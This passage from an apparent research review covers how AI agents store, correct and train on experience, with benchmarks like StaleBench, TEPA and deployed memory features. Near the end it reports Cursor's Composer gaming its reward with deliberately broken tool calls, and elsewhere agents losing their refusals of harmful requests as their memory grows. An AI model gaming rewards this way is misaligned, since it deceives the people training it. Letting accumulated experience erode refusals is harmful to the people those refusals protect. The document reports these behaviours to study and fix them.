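q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A note with ten confirmations and no conflicts has a q of 11/12, or about 0.92. TEPA withdraws a note when q falls below 0.3, which would take 25 conflicts here. A second, faster rule withdraws a note with at least three recent outcomes if fewer than 34% of them were successes. Withdrawn notes go to an archive, where people can inspect them, and later evidence can bring them back into use.

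With TEPA, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time during the reversal. The failures, two tasks in forty, were how it found out that the rule had changed. When Zhou and colleagues removed the withdrawal step, success fell to 21.1%. Clearing the whole memory after failures gave only 79.6%, probably because it also deleted notes that were still true.

TEPA needs very little computing, but it does worse than the append-only memory when the rule is stable. Over all four phases it beat the append-only memory by 16.7 percentage points. The reversal alone should have contributed 18.5 points, so TEPA must have done about 2 points worse on average in the other three phases. It probably fell behind in the phase when the old rule came back, because the append-only memory was then right again.

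These tests favour the repair in two ways. The agent was a fixed program, which removed chance variation but also meant it could not notice that a note looked old. TEPA also received correct labels, and when 20% of them were wrong, its success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for questions about facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89.0% on these questions and append-only memory scored 58.3%, but replacing each old fact with the new one also scored 89.0%. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4%, half the score of append-only memory.

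The repair restored most of the benefit of experience in the tool tests, but it achieved less when the changing facts were a user's preferences. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tries out new notes before using them 87.2%. The repair removed the harm from outdated memories, but over the whole series TEPA was statistically indistinguishable from no memory.

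### Finding the current version of a fact

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams. A memory store might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both sentences resemble the question of which team Sagan is with now, so a search by similarity does not reliably rank the later one first. In the test, such a search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions.

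Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version remained in the text that the model read. One of the two models that Murshed tested gave worse answers with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. In another comparison, two memories returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the lower results. When the text showed no dates, answer accuracy differed between them by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with the other.

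Overwriting the old version avoids this problem. It put the current version first 97.2% of the time and needed fewer than half as many entries. But the system has to detect that two sentences concern the same fact. When later sentences used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a system that looked for exact names fell to 16.9%. Approximate name matching raised this to 71.4%. Matching the names in the question instead gave 83.1%, but left every outdated version in the store.

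A model can also choose an outdated value even when it reads the full history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B chose an outdated value 61% to 66% of the time, whether it read the whole history or used one of three memory systems.

Overwriting an old record may also remove something the agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) followed agents that overwrote their memory at every step. After the environment rejected an invalid action, the memory still held the error message two steps later in 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. The agents then tried the same invalid actions again. *EvoArena* (2026) adds that keeping only the latest state in memory can obscure why it changed.

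These findings are compatible with the case against append-only memory, though they seem to contradict it. An agent needs the old record as history but shouldn't retrieve it as current fact. An archive like TEPA's meets both needs, but it requires extra storage and a way to tell which entries belong together.

### One false note in Pokémon

Other notes are wrong when the agent writes them. In Anthropic's Pokémon study, Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon, with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Qubit reports that Claude used a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark. The building is by the entrance, but Claude's notes placed it on the eastern side, so each time Claude left the building, it concluded that it was already past the cave.

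Near the entrance there is also a ledge that a player can step down from but not climb. With the false note, Claude fell from this ledge three times. After the third fall it walked back to the previous town, and it never reached Cerulean City, beyond the cave, in that run.

Anthropic then ran "dreaming", its version of consolidation, on the same folder of notes. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

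The log was essential because merging and tidying the notes alone would have given no reason to doubt the location, and might have repeated it more neatly. Claude started making progress again after the repair, so in this case the repair brought a gain as well as stopping a loss. But there was only one run in each condition, so Claude could have found the way by luck.

Checking also takes computing power, so an agent can't keep rechecking every note. According to Qubit, Anthropic's researchers recommend checking most often the notes that go out of date easily and those the model uses often. They advise similar care with notes that load at the start of every task, because an error there affects all later work.

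Models don't necessarily choose well which memories to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models six memories and a limited number of checks. One memory stated a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. The models could follow a link to the evidence, but they frequently relied on the old constraint without doing so. Rules for selecting which memories to check restored accurate decisions.

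### Copying past work, errors included

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues describe "experience-following", in which an agent's output tends to closely resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. This is useful if the stored work was good, but if it contained an error, the agent is likely to copy the error, and the record of the new task becomes another bad example.

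A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could spread. If each new piece of work copies an earlier one, and 5% of the copies of correct work acquire an error, about 64% of the work is wrong after 20 rounds. If a check rejects nine out of ten faulty results before they enter the store, the share of faulty records settles at about 0.6%.

Xiong and colleagues tested such a repair by adding records selectively and deleting ones that had proved unhelpful. This raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over a memory that simply kept growing. The agent can therefore keep gaining from experience, but only where there is a way to judge its work.

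### How memory ages over fifty sessions

Even true and current notes become less useful as a store grows. Zhu, Ro and colleagues called this decline "aging" in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) and measured it in ten memory systems. They generated conversations in areas such as research, software and personal planning, spread over 50 sessions. They asked the systems questions with known answers at ten points between the 8th and 50th sessions.

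They distinguish four causes. In compression, the system drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory. In interference, the fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out. In revision, the agent answers with an outdated value. In maintenance, an event such as a change of model removes facts from the store. The table gives the losses for six systems running GPT-6 Luna. Compression is the percentage of facts no longer in memory, interference is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and revision is the percentage of changed facts for which the agent gave an outdated value.

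| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| A-Mem | 0 | 36 | 74 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Running summary | 56 | 21 | 13 |
| Repeated consolidation | 97 | 17 | 4 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 |

The system that repeatedly consolidated its memory kept up with changes best but lost nearly everything else. It had to stay within a word limit, so recent updates displaced facts that had never changed. Searching the raw history lost no facts but returned outdated ones more than half the time.

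Unlike the append-only failure in the tool tests, this kind of aging usually shrinks the gain from memory without turning it into a loss, because an agent with no memory could hardly answer questions about earlier sessions. Still, a confident wrong answer can be worse than none. As similar entries accumulated, the agent that searched raw history rarely admitted that it didn't know, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

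To find which part needed repair, Zhu and colleagues first gave the agent perfect retrieval from its own memory store, then gave it the relevant passages of the original conversations. If perfect retrieval fixes the answers, the search was at fault. If only the original passages fix them, the system failed when it wrote the memory. If the answers are still wrong with those passages, the model isn't using the evidence it has.

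A stronger model fixes only the steps it carries out. When GPT-6 Luna replaced the older GPT-4o-mini throughout, the loss of facts from self-managed notes fell from 76% to 9%. Interference in the search over raw history stayed at 37 points, because the search had selected the wrong passages before the model read anything. Using a stronger model to write every note also costs more. Keeping old facts available only preserves a gain, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether an agent whose memory has deteriorated less learns new things faster.

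All approaches had difficulty with questions that require an agent to combine entries from many sessions, such as how many items belong to a group or how often a value has changed. Accuracy on these questions fell even when the whole history was in the context window. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping a running record of such totals as the changes happen.

Their main figures may also be too favourable, because a direct question names the fact that the agent has to find. But an agent asked to write an email to "my gym" has to realise that it needs a stored name or address. Accuracy was lower on requests like this, and most failed replies still looked complete.

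### More tools, skills and helpers

Skills can become harder to use well as a repository grows. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes skills that worked early on but that agents reuse after the environment has changed, because nothing retests them before they run. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied a different effect of growth in *EvoHarnessBench*, a benchmark in which all the tools, skills or helper agents keep working and only their number increases.

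Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* has 802 tasks, mostly office work such as customer service and human resources. It adds capabilities in three to six stages, with common ones first and rare ones later, and no stage removes any, according to the project's web page. In the main test, each stage starts with a new agent that has no memory of earlier stages. If later agents do worse on an old task, the cause must be the larger number of capabilities to choose from, or chance.

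The measure is backward transfer, a term from research on catastrophic forgetting:

BWT = Σ nᵢ [ P(T, i) − P(i, i) ] / Σ nᵢ

Here i is the stage that introduced a group of tasks, and nᵢ is the number of tasks in the group. P(i, i) is the agent's success on the group at that stage, and P(T, i) is its success on the same tasks at the final stage T. The sum leaves out the last group. Ke and colleagues report BWT as a relative change, so a hypothetical agent that solves 20 of 40 tasks when they first appear and 15 of the same 40 at the end has a BWT of −25%.

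The worst result was a loss of 34.7%, when the coding agent Codex had to delegate its work to a growing pool of helper agents. The worst results for tools and skills were losses of 5.3% and 4.0%. The 34.7% loss was on Agents' Last Exam, a set of very hard tasks of which Codex passed only about 4% to 5% in this setting, so it may reflect a difference of only one or two tasks.

Ke and colleagues found some evidence of how such losses happen by comparing the helpers an agent called on the office tasks before and after the pool grew. The selection had changed by 25% on tasks the agent could no longer solve, and by 13% on tasks it still could. Mostly the agent had stopped calling helpers it needed, and it had seldom switched to new ones.

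A larger harness wasn't always harmful. Agents with the full catalogue of tools passed 30.2% of the office tasks, compared with 26.0% for agents that received only the tools each task required. The agents with the full catalogue used nearly three times as many tokens.

Ke and colleagues then let agents learn between stages by storing memories, rewriting their instructions or revising the harness code. On the office tasks with helper agents, revising the harness code raised the pass rate from 8.8% to 18.5%. But on Agents' Last Exam with a growing set of tools, storing raw trajectories lowered the pass rate from 12.2% to 7.9% and used about 80% more tokens.

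Some repairs helped agents keep old abilities but made them worse at new tasks. With growing sets of tools, both Meta-Harness and GEPA, a method that rewrites instructions, improved results on earlier tasks. But on Agents' Last Exam, learning at each stage lowered success on that stage's new tasks, by 28.5% with GEPA and 11.1% with Meta-Harness. Compounding requires experience to make new kinds of task easier to learn, but here it made them harder.

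### Several agents writing at once

Sharing a store should let each agent benefit from what the others find, but it creates another way to lose facts. In its study of agent memory, Anthropic had several agents record facts from contracts. When they all wrote to one table at once, 41 of the 57 facts survived.

The likely cause is what programmers call a lost update. Two agents open the same table, each adds a row to its own copy, and the second agent to save overwrites the first one's row without either getting an error.

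When each contract had its own page, all 57 facts survived. This arrangement adds little overhead while the agents are writing, but answering a question about every contract then requires reading many pages. It also works only if two agents don't need to edit the same page. With this loss removed, a larger team can add facts faster, but no individual agent gets better at finding them.

### Less caution after more experience

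The tests so far measure whether an agent does its work correctly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested safety instead, and found that agents learning from their own records can become less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when their weights are frozen.

Experience-following may explain this. A store of successful work consists mostly of tasks where the agent did what the user asked, so it contains few examples of refusing. Feedback can distort behavior in a similar way. If customers give high ratings whenever a service agent offers a refund, the agent may learn from its records to offer refunds to people who only wanted an answer.

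Telling agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it is a weak fix because it asks the model to resist the same examples that the harness supplies to guide it. A task-completion score wouldn't reveal the problem and might even rise. A builder could detect it by giving the same harmful requests to the agent and its reset control and comparing how often each refuses.

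### When a new model inherits the store

Companies replace their models often, so a memory repository is more useful if it survives the change. After session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory. They then compared the facts left at session 50 with those in a matching run that kept the original model.

When a new model took over, results for stores that the agent searches changed by at most 3 percentage points. Results for memories that the model rewrites were much less stable and tended to move toward the level the new model reaches on its own. When GPT-6 Luna took over self-managed notes from GPT-4o-mini, the share of facts that survived was 21 points higher. With the reverse switch, it was 18 points lower.

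Switching to a newer model can also damage a memory built by an older one. In the consolidating memory, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower after a switch from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 than when Haiku 4.5 stayed in place. Haiku 5.5 condenses more heavily in this design, losing 88% of facts when it runs the memory from the start, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. Keeping raw records that no model may rewrite could protect the facts, but raw records bring interference and outdated answers.

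These figures measure whether facts survive, not whether a successor performs better because of them. Qwen did benefit from GLM's programs in Lenton and colleagues' puzzle experiment, but GLM was the stronger model. Usually a stronger model replaces a weaker one, and it may already have much of the knowledge its predecessor recorded.

Instructions may become outdated faster than facts. Qubit reports that the more advanced Claude models did better when they chose what to record, so detailed rules that help a weaker model might hold back its successor. But GLM's gains from expert guidance in the puzzle experiment suggest that a stronger model doesn't always need less instruction. A company could check whether its old instructions still help by running the new model on the same tasks three times: with the old notes and instructions, with the notes alone, and with neither.

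## Experiments that train the model on its own experience

A company that replaces its model can pass on the old repository only as text, which the new model has to find, read and follow again in every session. Training puts the lessons from those records into the weights instead. Of the methods Lenton and colleagues tried on their puzzles, only training clearly helped with unfamiliar types, which makes it important to whether gains compound.

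### From records to weights

The simplest method is imitation. Developers select trajectories that ended well and adjust the model's weights to make the same actions more likely in the same situations. But good trajectories contain few mistakes, so a model that has only imitated them gets little practice at recovering from its own. A method called DAgger addresses this by letting a student model act, mistakes included, and asking a teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached.

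Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, only a score for each attempt. In a widely used version called GRPO, the agent attempts one task several times, and the "advantage" of each attempt is

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the agent learns nothing. This often happens when a weak agent attempts hard tasks.

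Either method can change all the weights or train only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside them. The usual kind, LoRA, keeps a table of weights W frozen and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, while B and A with a width of 8 hold 64,000 numbers in total. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

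### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different skills share the same weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its error on billing work is (w − 2)², and its error on legal work is (w + 1)². Training on billing moves w to 2, where the billing error is zero. Training on legal work alone then moves w to −1, and the billing error rises to 9. A real model has billions of weights, so some setting of them may well give low error on both jobs, but training on legal examples alone doesn't steer the weights toward it.

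Mixing old examples into the new training helps the model retain what it learned earlier, but the amount of training grows with experience. An agent that retrains once on all its records after each of 200 tasks processes 20,100 records in total, compared with 200 if it trains only on the newest. The training method also affects forgetting. Lenton and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts caused less forgetting than imitation, but they also cite research in which reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting over a series of tasks.

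Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Forager* (2026), a test environment for reinforcement learning, shows this problem in current continual-learning agents. The known remedies helped, but state construction helped most. It builds a summary of past observations for the agent to act on, so even agents that learn through their weights benefited from a kind of memory outside those weights.

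### A separate adapter for each mistake

Keeping each lesson in its own adapter can avoid overwriting old lessons. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, a system that does this without a stronger teacher. When an agent fails a task, it reviews its trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The system trains an adapter on these examples in about a minute and a half, adds it to a library, and lets the agent try again. For each later task, the system loads the adapter whose original task has the most similar description.

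On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for AI assistants, Self-Direction raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.8% to 55.8%. Some of the gain comes from trying again, since three independent attempts without a lesson solved 49.7% of the tasks at least once. Self-Direction also allows a final attempt without the adapter. The agent averaged 2.10 attempts per task, which implies that it solved roughly 20 of the 28 extra tasks with an adapter and the other 8 on that final attempt.

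The success rate was 10.3 points lower when the same reflections were put into the context window instead of an adapter. Collecting them in a shared skills file also did worse than adapters. These results fit the earlier finding that agents often overlook condensed lessons, since an adapter affects the model's output even if the model doesn't attend to a note.

The lessons also helped with other tasks. Adapters from easier GAIA tasks raised success by 10.5 points on harder tasks that the agent had not seen, and three adapters from one group of office tasks raised success on another group from 75.0% to 87.5%. However, a mismatched adapter made the agent worse than the plain model. A library of adapters is still an experience repository that depends on retrieval, but its entries are no longer readable. When Kansal and colleagues put all the reflections into a single adapter, it was less effective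 than separate adapters.

### A student with a stronger teacher

Lenton and colleagues used a single adapter and retrained it as the agent worked. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, and the teacher was the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. As Qwen worked through the stream of 200 puzzles, they asked GLM for its own reply in each situation Qwen met. GLM could read a page of expert playing rules that Qwen never saw. Between puzzles, they trained Qwen to produce GLM's replies, including the reasoning. Each round of training used all the puzzles so far except a tenth held back as a check. They kept a new adapter only if it predicted GLM's replies to the held-back puzzles better than the old one did.

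After the stream, the trained Qwen used 57% less feedback than its untrained control on familiar types of puzzle and 29% less on unseen types. The program library had reduced Qwen's feedback use by 65% on familiar types, but not measurably on unseen ones. Of the 100 unseen puzzles, the trained model solved an average of 49 and the control 19.

Part of this improvement was only the model learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved about 32 unseen puzzles in a plain loop without the harness, so about 13 of the 30 extra solutions only recovered what it had lost by using the harness. On the unseen test, the trained model used 60% of its feedback budget. That was 29% less than the control, which used 85%, but only about 17% less than untrained Qwen in the plain loop, which used about 73%.

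Written rules could have supplied some of the rest. When Lenton and colleagues gave untrained Qwen the page of rules that its teacher had read, it solved 22 to 33 unseen puzzles per run and saved 9%. Training saved a further 19% of the control's spending. The trained model had also picked up the good general habit of asking for a demonstration before answering. Untrained Qwen answered 35% of the unseen puzzles without asking for one, Qwen with the rules did so on 5%, and trained Qwen never did.

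The test has a small flaw, because the researchers had also used 23 of the 100 unseen puzzles to choose their training settings. Without those puzzles, the saving is 27%.

The comparison with notes is unequal because training used far more material. It used 21,047 of GLM's replies, which came to 21.3 million tokens with their reasoning. The files that GLM wrote for Qwen in the notes experiment came to about 89,000 tokens, less than half a percent as much. Qwen's context window could have held only a small fraction of the training material, so the ability to use that much is a real advantage of training. But the experiment doesn't show that Qwen would learn more from the same material by training on it than by reading it as text.

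Qwen also didn't discover the skill by itself, since its own play determined which situations it learned about, but GLM supplied the right moves. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning from the outcome of each puzzle, with no teacher. It stalled after a few early wins because Qwen rarely succeeded, which left little to learn from. A third method showed Qwen GLM's move and used Qwen's own responses to train it to act the same way without seeing the move. Those responses often treated the move as one Qwen had already made, and Qwen learned that mistake and ended up playing worse than before training. A company whose agent already runs on the best available model has no stronger teacher, so these failures matter more for compounding than the 29% does.

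Forgetting was not a problem in this experiment, probably because each round of training could draw on all the earlier puzzles. In the largest version, the model saved 55% on the half of the puzzle types it had practised most recently and 47% on the half it had practised least recently, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Improving the store and the agent together

When training changes an agent, notes that used to help it may stop helping. *Complementary RL* (Muhtar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in MiniHack, a simple maze game. One agent trained without stored experience, another had a fixed store collected beforehand, and a third had a store that a fixed model kept adding to during training. The fixed store helped at first, but its advantage shrank steadily as the agent improved. The growing store helped only marginally, because the model that wrote its lessons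 did not get better at choosing what a stronger agent needed.

Their solution trains two models at once. The actor does the tasks, and the extractor reads each finished trajectory and then adds a lesson to the store, revises the one the actor used, or does nothing. The extractor receives a reward of +1 when an attempt guided by one of its lessons succeeds and −1 when it fails. It also periodically merges stored lessons to remove duplicates and conflicts. In single-task tests, the method performed 10% better than reinforcement learning without stored experience.

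The extractor's reward is a rough measure of a lesson's value, because a lesson gets full credit even when the actor would have solved the task without it. A fairer reward would compare attempts made with the lesson to attempts made without it, and the system already produces both. When every attempt received stored lessons, the actor stopped improving early and came to depend on them. Muhtar and colleagues therefore withhold lessons from half of the attempts and calculate advantages separately for each half. Training collapsed when they calculated advantages for both halves together.

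Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use an agent's reviews of its own work in two ways. After each attempt, the agent writes a lesson for its store and estimates what share of the task it completed, φ. (This φ is unrelated to the exponent in the stock model.) It then receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

bonus = max(φ − best success rate so far on this task, 0)

Suppose an agent's best set of attempts at a shopping task succeeded 25% of the time. An attempt that finds the right product but fails to buy it might count as 60% complete and earn a bonus of 0.35. The agent then learns from a failure that would otherwise score zero. Once the agent succeeds 75% of the time, the same failure earns no bonus.

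RetroAgent retrieves lessons based on how similar the old task is to the current one, how much the lesson has helped before, and how rarely the agent has tried it. Favoring rarely tried lessons lets the agent find out whether they are useful. In one version, training also rewards the agent for correctly judging whether it succeeded, which directly addresses unreliable self-assessment.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, RetroAgent exceeded ordinary GRPO's success rates by 18.3% on household tasks, 15.4% on web shopping, 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9% on Minesweeper. RetroAgent changes both the reward and the memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of stored lessons.

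Gains could compound in both systems, because a better agent produces better trajectories, which yield better lessons. But a higher final score doesn't show that learning sped up. On a fixed set of tasks, RetroAgent's bonus must also shrink to zero as the agent masters them. Researchers could test for compounding by moving the trained extractor or reviewer to an unfamiliar environment with a new actor, then measuring how quickly that actor learns. The improver in the Hyperagents study passed a similar test once.

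### Training on sequences instead of single tasks

Most agents train on separate tasks, each starting from a clean environment, but then have to work among their own leftover files and earlier mistakes. Romain Froger and colleagues studied the consequences in *No Reset* (2026). According to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), they turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carried over. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sessions.

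The proposed remedy, Seq-RL, applies reinforcement learning to whole sequences of tasks so that an agent can learn how its actions in one task affect the next. It made agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without more training. Voss reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

Robot experiments suggest how large such effects can be. *CRONOS* (2026) had robot-control models perform four tasks in a row without stopping. Models trained with and without resets did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after ordinary training. By the fourth, training without resets had nearly doubled one model's success rate and nearly tripled another's, and the pattern was similar on unfamiliar sequences. This widening gap isn't evidence of compounding,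 because the models had finished training before the test. Those trained without resets coped better with the state in which earlier tasks had left the scene, but they didn't learn faster during the test.

A session without resets also carries over things that an experience repository should leave out. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, cleared the environment once partway through and compared accuracy after that point with accuracy in an uninterrupted session. Clearing it helped where the uninterrupted session had done badly and hurt where it had done well. This is plausible, but the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they used for the comparison. Any scores that were low by chance would tend to rise on a second run, even without a reset.

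Chen (2026) describes "Connect the Dots", a framework that trains agents to keep better notes. Its training sequences alternate between solving a task and updating the agent's written context about its environment, with the aim of improving performance on later tasks. The facts stay in text, and training adjusts the model's weights to make it better at recording and using them. If that skill transfers to new environments, an agent could gain useful experience faster, so this is a more direct attempt at compounding than training on the facts themselves.

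### What notes still do better

Storing experience in weights has generalized better, at least on puzzles, but it costs more. Training Qwen took 263 GPU-hours and cost $1,182, and GLM's replies cost another $71. That is about $6 per puzzle, not counting the cost of running Qwen. Much of the computing was wasted, since 152 of the 177 training rounds ended with the same adapter they started with. Self-Direction costs far less per lesson, but each of its adapters takes up about 85 megabytes. A thousand of them would fill 85 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for a thousand one-page notes.

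However, notes have to fit in the context window, and Kansal and colleagues found that their agent's failed trajectories and reflections would have needed more than ten times the available space.

Notes are much easier to inspect and correct than adapters. If the billing team replaces its database, anyone can edit one line of the note, and TEPA can withdraw it automatically after a few failures. If the old command is in a shared adapter along with hundreds of other lessons, the team has to train on corrected examples, which may disturb something else. With a separate adapter for each lesson, the team could delete the faulty one, but it would have to identify it from the task description and the agent's behaviour, because nobody can read a lesson from an adapter's weights.

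Training on experience also creates a privacy risk. A company can keep each customer's notes in a separate folder, but everyone who uses a model uses all of its weights. Lenton and colleagues warn that a system that learns from many people could reveal to one person what it learned from another, a risk their abstract puzzles can't measure. A separate adapter for each customer would prevent such leaks, but would also stop customers from benefiting from one another's experience.

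For now, the evidence favours using both training and notes. General habits, such as asking for a demonstration before answering, are good candidates for training because they stay useful and reveal nothing about anyone. Facts that may change or that belong to one customer are safer in notes.

### One learner with many users

A company that runs thousands of copies of an agent could let each copy learn separately and then combine their weights, but combining them is hard. In the single-weight example, a copy trained on billing ends with a weight of 2 and a copy trained on legal work ends with a weight of −1. Their average is 0.5, which has an error of 2.25 on both jobs. The company could instead train one model on the trajectories from all the copies, but this makes the privacy problem worse.

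Lenton and colleagues tested the second approach. One student served two or four users at once and trained on all their puzzles. Each user had 25 puzzle types that no other user had. On the unseen test, the student saved more feedback with two users than with one, but four users brought no further gain. The researchers suspected that training was stopping too early, because each round ended after about 30 steps without improvement, regardless of the amount of material. They therefore trained the student again on each run's complete records, without interruptions.

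| Users | Puzzle types in training | Saved on unseen puzzles, training during the stream | Saved on unseen puzzles, retrained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 29% | 28% |
| 2 | 50 | 40% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | 39% | 46% |

With proper training, the saving on unseen puzzles kept rising with the number of users. Pooling helped little on the puzzle types its users had already brought, where the student saved 57% with one user and 59% with four after retraining.

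These figures give a rough estimate of φ, the exponent in the stock model that measures how much existing lessons help to produce new ones. After retraining, a student that had learned from 25 puzzle types needed 72% as much feedback as its control on a new type. With 50 types it needed 62%, and with 100 it needed 54%. Four times as much experience therefore made a given amount of feedback about 1.33 times as effective. Since 4 to the power of 0.2 is 1.32, φ is about 0.2, and each of the two doublings gives nearly the same value.

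This is the clearest sign in the puzzle experiments that experience speeds up further learning. However, the skill came from a teacher, and some of the saving reflects better use of the harness. More users also meant both more puzzles and more puzzle types, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

With φ at 0.2, the stock of lessons levels off at (a/δ)^1.25, so doubling the number of users who feed one learner raises that level to about 2.4 times what it was. Two separate learners would together hold twice the original stock, but each user could use only half of those lessons. Pooling is therefore valuable mainly because everyone can use what anyone has learned, and only slightly because lessons help to produce more lessons. Real customers would gain less if their work overlapped.

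Patel also expects a better model to attract more users and harder work. If φ is 0.2, the extra work would have to add another 0.8 to the exponent to produce lasting acceleration. That means each doubling of what the model knows would have to bring in about 74% more useful experience, from work the model could still learn something new from.

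## What deployed agents show

Only agents with real customers can show whether a better model does correspondingly more useful work. Several large companies now sell agents with memory, and some have published results. Most of the figures come from companies that profit from the product, and none shows how the gain changed over many months.

### Memory features and human-approved loops

Anthropic introduced memory for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, on 23 April 2026, and dreaming on 6 May, according to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the memories are files, which several agents can share and developers can export or restore to an earlier version. Dreaming began as a research preview, so developers had to request access. They can choose whether dreaming updates the memory automatically or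 waits for a person's approval.

Other companies have similar features. On 16 April, OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that its coding agent would remember preferences and learn from previous actions. The feature is off by default, and Codex writes its memories in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Google made its Agent Memory Bank generally available in late July, as Mitchell reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, turned on memory by default for individual subscribers to its coding assistant in March, according to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026).

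Microsoft's agent memory stores procedures, each describing when to use it and which steps and checks to carry out. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks of office and customer-service work, but gives no results from customers.

Some companies let an agent propose changes to its own skill files but leave the decision to people. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* describes such an outer loop for an agent that sorts incoming bug reports. Every Monday, a second agent collects the past week's corrections, such as a label that a maintainer changed. It works out why the first agent went wrong and opens a pull request, which the maintainers can accept or reject. Warp wants the agent to propose general principles, because a rule for one case won't cover the next. Lenton and colleagues' puzzle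 experiments suggest caution, since general advice saved their agents nothing while exact programs saved a lot. Warp's guide contains no measurements of whether general principles help its agent.

### Results with a comparison group

GitHub has published the best evidence from real users. Its assistant, Copilot, stores each fact with the lines of code that support it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a version number that has to match in three files. Before a later agent uses a stored fact, it rereads the supporting lines, and its instructions encourage it to store a correction if the code contradicts the memory. When GitHub planted false memories to test this, the agents found the contradictions in every case.

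GitHub then compared agents with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the pull requests from agents with memory and 83% of those from agents without it, so the unmerged share was about 40% lower with memory. For code reviews, positive feedback rose only from 75% to 77%. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

The test resembles a reset control, but GitHub doesn't say how long it ran or whether the difference grew. Copilot's design limits accumulation. In *Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*, GitHub (2026) says that memories expire after 28 days, although an agent that confirms a memory can store it again for another 28. If agents store one fact a day and never renew any, the store stops growing at 28 facts. Expiry protects against drift, but it also deletes knowledge that agents need only a few times a year.

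Cursor, which sells a code editor, trains its models on what users do. The first was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

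0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore show nothing when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage was equal, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but has a natural limit.

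Cursor later applied the method to its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. With the new version, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. They don't report how long the test ran or how much each successive update improved the results.

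Cursor charts Composer's training score over successive versions, but the score can rise without any benefit to users. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

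Researchers at the University of Washington have built agents that keep software services running and write a report after each failure. Each report records the symptoms, cause and repair, and the agents condense the reports into general lessons, such as checking port numbers against the configuration. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Long Game* that stored reports cut the average repair time by 38%.

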